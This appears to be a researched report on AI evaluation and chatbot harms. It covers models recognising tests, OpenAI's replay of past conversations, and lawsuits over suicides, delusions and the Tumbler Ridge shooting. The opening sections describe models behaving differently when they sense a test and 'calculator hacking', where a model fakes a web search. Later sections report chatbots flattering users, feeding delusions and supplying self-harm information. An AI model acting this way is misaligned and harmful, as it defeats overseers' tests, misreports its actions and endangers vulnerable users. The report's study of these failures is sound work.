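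Newer models are better at recognizing when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) compared 12 models on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in every family of closed models the newer release scored higher than the older one.

A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested unprompted. In tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurements of activity inside a model, which suggested that the model thought it was being tested in about 26 per cent of problems from a standard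 coding benchmark and in under 1 per cent of real conversations.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes how models answer, but the size of the effect is harder to establish, because a model may notice a test and still answer as it would have anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to reduce its recognition of tests, and its answers became more like those in ordinary use. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to act covertly against their instructions. The models then acted covertly less often, but they also became more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the test.

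*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether an advanced model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

More realistic tests would help, but only to a limited extent. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that companies probably don't yet use models in some dangerous situations, so a capable model in one of these situations might reasonably suspect a test, however well the testers disguise it.

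### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's researchers have tried to avoid several of these problems by testing unreleased models on past conversations, a method they call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. Automated graders count known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit checks for new ones. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with their forecasts.

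The sample consists of real conversations, so it includes subjects and long exchanges that testers might not think to write, and it gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. When tested on these conversations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. The method would probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery if OpenAI had graded the answers for flattery or its auditors had recognised it as a fault.

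Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. In 13 cases, the rate of misbehavior in real use changed by at least half. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts on forbidden content did so in 7. They also compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall, partly because many rates had hardly changed. The researchers fixed these forecasts before looking at the results, though they had revised the simulation method after GPT-5.4's release.

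Outside evaluators can't normally use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from recent private data were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those from WildChat by a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough for a rough independent check, at least for a chatbot. Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other software, which the testers must simulate.

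Tests before release still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Even their audit of about 700,000 real answers after GPT-5.4's release could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000, so it could not have ruled out the once-in-100,000 failure in the example above.

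The method also badly underestimated some failures that were common enough to find. One was what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. A simulation would have revealed this behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. For GPT-5.4, however, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute the gap to differences between the simulated and real software, which they think they can fix. The method also missed a rise in answers that broke OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance. It predicted 10.6 per 100,000, slightly below the previous model's 12.6, but the rate in real use was 32.1.

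## What harm have chatbots done to users' mental health and safety?

Emotional reliance, which OpenAI's simulation underestimated, is a recurring subject in dozens of lawsuits over ChatGPT. Families and former users allege that chatbots deepened delusions, answered questions about suicide methods and drew people away from relatives who could have helped. Chat logs are often good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without it. Neither of the two best-known cases has resolved whether the chatbot caused the harm, because one ended in a settlement and the other is still before a court in San Francisco.

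### Kinds of evidence

The table runs roughly from the strongest to the weakest evidence that chatbots cause harm.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Whether a chatbot, or one design of it, changes how people feel or behave | Usually short, with light use, and too small to detect rare events such as suicide |
| Clinical case reports and health records | That a patient fell ill or got worse while using a chatbot, with a diagnosis and medical history | Usually no comparison group, and doctors record only what they notice |
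| Surveys | How many people seek support from chatbots and what they think of it | Answers cannot separate the effects of use from the reasons for it |
| Court complaints with chat logs | What a chatbot wrote to a particular person, and when | Lawyers choose the excerpts, and only the worst outcomes reach court |
| Tests in which researchers pose as users | How a chatbot responds to a certain kind of user | Nobody in the test is actually at risk |

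Which kind of evidence is strongest depends on the question. A full chat log is better evidence than any trial for determining whether a safeguard failed on a given night.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI's app lets people talk to invented characters, some modelled on figures from films and television. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of such conversations. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired the founders. Her claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

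Garcia alleged that her son formed a romantic and sexual attachment to one character and withdrew from everything else in his life. In his last exchange with the chatbot, it urged him to "come home" to it, and he died moments later. Those words do not mention death, so a filter that scored each message separately would probably not have flagged them.

Character.AI expressed its condolences and said it had added protections, including a message directing users to a suicide hotline. In court, it argued that the US constitution protected the chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, and she allowed product-liability claims about the app's design. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents Garcia, noted that she also kept the founders in the case and accepted that Garcia had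 sufficiently alleged that Google knew of the dangers. A judge assumes at this stage that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app had caused the boy's death.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not publish, so no jury will decide that question. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes a Texas case from December 2024 in which parents alleged that a chatbot had told their 17-year-old son that murdering them was a reasonable response to limits on his time online.

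Character.AI had already ended open-ended conversations for users under 18 in November 2025. This was a much stronger step than a hotline message, but it came more than a year after Garcia's suit. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a licence to the technology, according to *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot makers. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company reported a winning bid of more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. It said the buyer would not receive the accounts and data of under-18s. Buyers in such sales can often take over assets free of earlier claims, so the product may outlast the company that people could sue over it.

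### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August, and their *First Amended Complaint* quotes many of Adam's conversations with ChatGPT.

By their account, Raine told ChatGPT about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts in late 2024. Over the following months, ChatGPT gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wanted to leave a sign that his family might notice, it urged him not to. On his last night, he uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and ChatGPT gave him a technical assessment of them. According to the complaint, he was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day by March.

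The family also cites scores from OpenAI's moderation software, which flagged 377 messages for self-harm. The rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Of the flagged messages, 181 scored above 50 per cent confidence and only 23 above 90 per cent, so the number that triggered action would have depended heavily on the threshold OpenAI set. The final photograph scored zero, so a system that checked only that image would have missed months of earlier warnings. The figures support the complaint that companies fail to act on warnings, but the flags were automated and do not prove that any employee read the conversation.

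In a court filing in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI said Raine had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. TechSpot reported that OpenAI attributed the harm to his "misuse" of the product and noted that its terms prohibited asking for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT just as the company had programmed it to work.

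Both sides may be describing the same conversations accurately. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between, which is similar to the failure in long conversations that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to the cause of his death, but the safeguards existed for users like him. The terms of use do little to protect a suicidal 16-year-old, though they may matter in law.

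In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. By December 17 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, so outsiders may eventually be able to judge the excerpts in context.

In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Raine case is one of them. By December Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, while a claim over a service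 usually requires proof of carelessness, so OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service.

Most of the people who died in the early cases were adults. The lawyers' motion to combine the cases lists five deaths, at ages 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The 23-year-old, Zane Shamblin, was too old for parental controls or age limits to have covered him. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that he told ChatGPT at about four in the morning that it was time to end his life, and that ChatGPT sent him an approving farewell.

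### What the companies knew before release

The Raines argue that OpenAI knew GPT-4o was unsafe before it launched the model in May 2024. They allege that Altman moved the launch up to the day before a Google event and personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming, and that the company squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week. Some of these allegations rest on press reports and public statements by people who worked at OpenAI. One employee said that managers had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. A spokeswoman told the Washington Post in 2024 that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

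If a court confirms the account, it would be strong evidence that a launch date cut testing short. Even so, longer testing might not have protected Raine. The employees said testing was squeezed for the team responsible for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons. That team's tests were not designed to find out how ChatGPT would treat a suicidal teenager over several months.

The family's point about test methods is more directly relevant. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, reports that GPT-4o scored 100 per cent for responding safely to requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5 per cent in a test with several rounds of conversation. The conversations in the second test may also have been harder in other ways, but the result still indicates that longer tests could have exposed a serious weakness. It doesn't show that OpenAI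 had seen that weakness when it released GPT-4o in May 2024.

Third, the Raines allege that OpenAI deliberately removed a safeguard from its written rules for its models in order to keep people talking. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. Under new rules, published five days before GPT-4o's launch, ChatGPT was to give people in distress space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

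The documents confirm that the rules changed, but their wording doesn't fully support the family's reading. The 2022 rule covered content that promoted or depicted self-harm, not every mention of suicide, and the later rules still prohibited encouraging or enabling it. A flat refusal can also leave someone in crisis without help. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended a middle course in which the chatbot states that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, then refers them to someone who can. Emails or test results from 2024 would be better evidence of OpenAI's motive than the rules are, and the lawsuit may reveal them.

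In February 2026, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that the first filings in such cases often leave out important circumstances (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). It also announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and a feature that lets an adult name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support.

### The states and the newest private suits

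On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its ten-count suit seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). In September, the state asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by a third party, Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported. The second request would cover OpenAI's other models as well as ChatGPT, the product that the suit blames for harming young people.

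Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse the company of giving dangerous medical advice through ChatGPT, encouraging paranoia, coaching people to harm themselves or others, and misleading the public about its safety testing, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. The number of states adds political weight but little independent evidence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states share the same lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical.

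OpenAI replied that its protections for young people are among the best in the industry, that no system can be perfect, and that any new rules should apply to every AI company. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content, and the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. It also said that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average. But most of these cases concern the heaviest users, and an average is little guide to how much time they spend on it.

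Some private suits concern more recent conversations. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, six months after OpenAI updated how ChatGPT handles mental health. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions and romanticised death, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he asked whether he should kill himself. The father's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the logs support these claims, it would be harder than in Raine's case to attribute the death to earlier illness or to a fault in an old version of ChatGPT.

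The same lawyers filed suits for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they developed psychosis. Both are recovering. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* summarises another case, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had.

Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's medical advice. David Rosenthal, 39, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose drugs and doses and reassured him when he went against his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He later went to hospital with mental health problems. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.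 Causation may be easier to examine in these cases because doctors know what the drugs do and can compare the advice with what the patient took.

### Trials and surveys

The trials mostly measure ordinary outcomes rather than the extreme ones in the lawsuits. In the main study by OpenAI and MIT, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues followed 981 adults for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one. They also varied whether people talked about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

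At first, people using the voice versions seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those using text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. In all the groups, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier, see less of other people and depend more on the chatbot. This doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot at random, but participants largely chose how long to use it, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial could not test whether using one is worse than using none. The average participant used it for about five minutes a day, while Raine used it for several hours.

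There is also trial evidence that chatbots can help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Half received it for four weeks and half joined a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent among users with depression and 31 per cent among those with anxiety, and users improved more than people on the waiting list. Comparison with a waiting list tends to exaggerate a treatment's benefit, because the people waiting know they are not being treated. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in. The trial is good evidence that a specialised, supervised chatbot can help, but much weaker evidence that a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT can help without supervision.

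Many young people already ask general chatbots for mental health advice. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that about 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those, 93 per cent found it helpful. That is a reason to take the benefits seriously and to be careful with bans. But users' approval also misled OpenAI about the flattering version of GPT-4o, and people who feel helped may still have received bad advice.

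### Delusions

Doctors have described patients whose delusions developed during long conversations with chatbots. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Pierre and colleagues report on a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot had encouraged this belief and told her she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping very little and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. The chat logs make it plausible that the chatbot contributed to her delusion, but a single case cannot separate its effect from those of sleep loss and stimulants.

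*Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (Olsen et al., 2026) searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. It found 38 patients, fewer than one in a thousand, whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worsening delusions. This is probably an undercount, because doctors had no routine reason to ask about chatbots and much of the period studied came before chatbots were widely used. The records also contain examples of patients using chatbots constructively.

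*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) provides the most detailed look at the conversations themselves. It covers about 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were more common in longer conversations. The study included only people who reported harm, so these percentages describe what happens in a delusional spiral but cannot show how many users experience one.

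Researchers have more control when they pose as users, as in the audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. In 2025 researchers for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT often began with a warning but went on to give detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury once the researchers said the information was for a presentation or school project, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. These tests are good evidence that particular safeguards fail, but they don't measure how often real teenagers encounter the failures or what happens to them afterwards.

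### The problem of causation

People in crisis seek out chatbots, so harm would be more common among heavy users even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 are in crisis, and half of them use a chatbot heavily, compared with a tenth of everyone else. Suppose also that one in ten of the people in crisis later harm themselves, whether or not they use a chatbot, and nobody else does. On average, 5 of the 140 heavy users would then harm themselves (3.6%), compared with 5 of the other 860 people (0.6%).

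| Group (invented numbers) | People | In crisis | Later harm themselves | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 140 | 50 | 5 | 3.6 per cent |
| Everyone else | 860 | 50 | 5 | 0.6 per cent |

Heavy users in this example are six times as likely to harm themselves, even though the chatbot has no effect. The same gap could also hide a benefit, because the table would look the same if the chatbot had prevented one of six cases among the heavy users.

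The size of ChatGPT's audience also makes it hard to tell how many suicides it contributed to. In September 2025 Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and still died. He applied ChatGPT's rough share of the world's population to the number of suicides worldwide. His figure is an estimate of how many people who died had used ChatGPT, and it would be much the same whether ChatGPT had caused none of the deaths or many of them.

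In an individual case, the timing and content of the messages can narrow the possible explanations for the harm. A chatbot that supplied a fact the user did not have, or talked the user out of seeking help, is more directly connected to what followed than one the person was merely using at the time. Courts also ask a different question from epidemiologists. Under California law, they generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which it can be even if illness or family troubles also contributed. A verdict for either side in the Raines' case against OpenAI would therefore not show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate.

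OpenAI is in a better position than outsiders to find out whether ChatGPT harms users. It already gives different versions of ChatGPT to randomly chosen users in A/B tests, so it could compare how often signs of delusion or suicidal planning appear in each group over the following weeks. Random assignment would keep the results from being skewed by troubled people choosing to use chatbots more. The comparison would still miss people who stopped using ChatGPT, and deaths are rare enough that even very large groups might not reveal a difference in death rates.

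## What happened when a company's own monitoring flagged a dangerous user?

It is still unclear whether anyone at OpenAI read the messages that its software flagged in Adam Raine's case, but staff did read flagged messages in another case. In June 2025 the software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. The company decided not to, and eight months later Van Rootselaar killed eight people.

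### From the flag to the attack

Over several days that June, Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. Some employees who discussed her messages thought they might signal real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's rule for contacting the police at the time required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Managers judged that her messages did not meet that standard, and the company banned her account.

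OpenAI confirmed much of this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on February 26, 2026. The company's vice president of global policy wrote that software had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police (O'Leary, 2026).

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed. The company found it only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. The victims' lawyers deny that she had to evade any safeguard. Futurism quotes their claim that she followed OpenAI's instructions for opening a new account after a ban.

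On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She killed eight people, but some accounts, including a report on the coroner's inquest in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*, give nine deaths because they include her own.

### What did the reviewers know?

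The lawsuits make stronger claims than the press reports. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), an amended complaint alleges that OpenAI's investigations team recommended referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company rejected the recommendation twice. A formal recommendation from a specialist team would carry more weight than the opinions of some employees. The plaintiffs also say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Claims Journal reported that OpenAI executive Jason Kwon called the claim that Lehane was involved "absolutely false". The company also denies that Altman took part, or that concern for its valuation or public image influenced the decision.

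Much of what Van Rootselaar wrote to ChatGPT became public on December 8. OpenAI had asked the federal court in San Francisco to keep the chat logs sealed, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and a US law on electronic communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected those arguments and withheld only narrow parts, such as advice on weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

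*'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) describes the exchanges quoted in the complaints. In spring 2025 Van Rootselaar wrote that she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack. ChatGPT allegedly replied that violent thoughts without intent to act on them were more common than people realised. She answered that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them. In other exchanges she said she had access to firearms, asked whether she should attack a shopping mall, and later wrote that she was going to do it. ChatGPT allegedly told her, "I'm not calling the cops."

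If reviewers had the exchange about the mall in June 2025, OpenAI's finding of no credible planning is much harder to defend. If she wrote it later, on the second account, OpenAI's monitoring missed a more explicit threat than the gun-violence scenarios that had led to the ban.

At least some of the alarming messages seem to date from after the ban. About six months before the attack, Van Rootselaar asked whether people would idolise her as a female mass shooter. The amended complaint also alleges that her last conversation, on the day of the attack, was titled "School Shooting Timing". If the logs contain that title, even a simple keyword filter could have caught the conversation.

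In a motion filed on December 6, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had declined more than 1,800 of her prompts and urged people to seek professional help in over 500 messages. These figures are evidence that the model's training often worked. But so many refusals to one user were also an unusually strong signal for the company's monitoring, even if some of the refusals concerned other subjects.

### New rules and an apology

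OpenAI's letter to Solomon described a broader test for police referrals. Staff can now judge a risk serious enough to refer even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the company's software.

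These changes were voluntary, and at least some of the work on them began before the attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before February 10, the company could have used them to review accounts it had banned under the old ones. She did not mention such a review. Reviewing only the cases staff had disagreed on would probably have taken little time.

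Altman told the town in a letter dated April 23 that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Solomon said the company's commitments did not go far enough.

### The lawsuits and Canadian policy

The parent of a 12-year-old girl with a severe brain injury sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March. Seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco in April, and thirty more plaintiffs followed on September 2. Those thirty had been present at the shooting, and some were students (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*,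 2026).

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI on September 21, bringing the number of federal lawsuits to 38, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). They want OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a replacement school, among other costs. Their central claim is that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. It draws on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 ruling in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens. No court has applied that duty to an AI company.

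OpenAI also says in its motion that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or to any plaintiff. OpenAI probably makes this point to distinguish the case from *Tarasoff*, where the patient had a particular victim in mind. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company wants the cases heard in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The U.S. court will hear the motion to dismiss on February 11, 2027, and has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

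In April 2026, no Canadian law required an AI company to report a threat it found. Two federal departments were reviewing the matter and expected to have preliminary recommendations by the summer. Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report on them. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

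### Why most flags are false alarms

Any rule for reporting users has to account for how few of them will ever attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company investigates the most serious cases further after software flags them and a person first reviews them, and it notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

An example with invented numbers shows why monitoring needs more than one stage. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom will attempt a mass attack in the coming year and talk to the chatbot about it. Very good monitoring software might flag 90 per cent of the future attackers and only one in every 1,000 other users. It would then flag 45 attackers and about 500,000 people who will not attack anyone, so only about one flag in 11,000 would be correct.

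| Stage (invented numbers) | People who will not attack | Future attackers | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | About 500 million | 50 | 1 in 10 million |
| After the software's flag | 500,000 | 45 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| After a first human review | 5,000 | 36 | About 1 in 140 |
| After a full investigation | 250 | 30 | About 1 in 9 |

The reviewers' workload depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms. At ten minutes each, 500,000 flags take about 83,000 hours to review, which is a year's work for 52 people who each spend 1,600 hours reading. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 100 instead, the company would need about 520 reviewers. If it kept only 52, they would have one minute for each flag and would probably miss more of the real threats. Raising the software's threshold would reduce the workload, but the software would miss more attackers.

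These numbers are a strong argument against letting software report people to the police automatically. They are a much weaker defence of the June 2025 decision, because Van Rootselaar's account had already passed through the stages that remove most false alarms. By the time a dozen employees were debating whether to call the police, she was far more likely to be dangerous than a random user, or even a random flagged user.

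### Privacy and the case for reporting more

OpenAI argues that it must protect the privacy of the vast majority who use ChatGPT responsibly. People bring up violence because they are writing fiction, studying history, following the news, or feeling afraid or angry. A wrong report exposes their private conversations to the police and may send officers to the home of someone who is ill and frightened. In countries where the police persecute dissidents, the consequences could be worse. People with violent thoughts might also stop mentioning them, giving the chatbot and the company's reviewers less chance to help.

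In the example, a company could lower its threshold by reporting everyone left after the first human review, without a full investigation. It would identify six more attackers, but it would also report 4,750 more people who were never going to attack anyone, or nearly 800 for each extra attacker. Police would have to investigate them all, and officers who kept finding nothing might take later reports less seriously.

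One argument for reporting more users to the police is that a needless police visit, though it can do real harm, usually does far less than a missed mass shooting. The police can also combine evidence that no single company has. Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, and she had joined online discussions about gun enthusiasts' videos. A report from OpenAI might have led investigators to connect these signs.

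The word "imminent" is also a poor guide to when help would be most useful. Managers may have been right that the attack was not imminent, since it came eight months after OpenAI reviewed the account, but the police, doctors or relatives could have intervened in that time. OpenAI's revised rules still use the word, although staff can now judge a risk to be imminent without a stated date or target.

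No one can know whether a report to the RCMP would have prevented the attack. The police might have lacked legal grounds to act, or might have visited and found nothing. Hindsight can also make the June decision look obviously wrong. A fairer judgement would compare it with other cases in which OpenAI's staff disagreed about calling the police. The decision would look more reasonable if one in 1,000 such users carried out an attack than if one in ten did.

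A company has options between banning a user and calling the police, such as notifying a parent. Judge Corley noted that Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT she was a minor. OpenAI can now notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when it detects possible acute distress, but it introduced these controls in autumn 2025, after the ban. They work only if a parent has set them up, and they would offer little protection where the parent is a potential victim.

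OpenAI's account of its process gives no figures for how many accounts its software flags, how many its staff review or how many they refer to the police. In the letter, O’Leary promised work on transparency about referrals but did not specify which numbers the company would publish. The number of flags and the time spent on each would indicate whether reviewers could handle a lower threshold. Judging the quality of the referrals would also require figures from the police, who are better placed to know how many led them to a real threat.

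## What harm has come from the images and text that chatbots generate?

Chatbots can also harm people who have never used one. A stranger can ask a chatbot for an altered photograph of a woman and publish it within minutes, and a lawyer can cite a court ruling that a chatbot made up.

The largest documented case involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own app and website and is also built into Musk's social network, X, where users can tag its public account. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, so the newest lawsuits name SpaceX.

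### What Grok's image editor allowed

xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for sexual images and videos in August 2025. Late that year it put Grok's image editor inside X. A user could then start from a photograph in somebody else's post and share the edited version on the same network, as Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, describes. The request could be as short as a reply that tagged Grok and asked it to put the woman in a bikini. A standalone chatbot shows the finished image to the person who asked for it, who then decides whether to share it. Grok's account posted it publicly by default.

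Use of Grok to generate images jumped on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting that day, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

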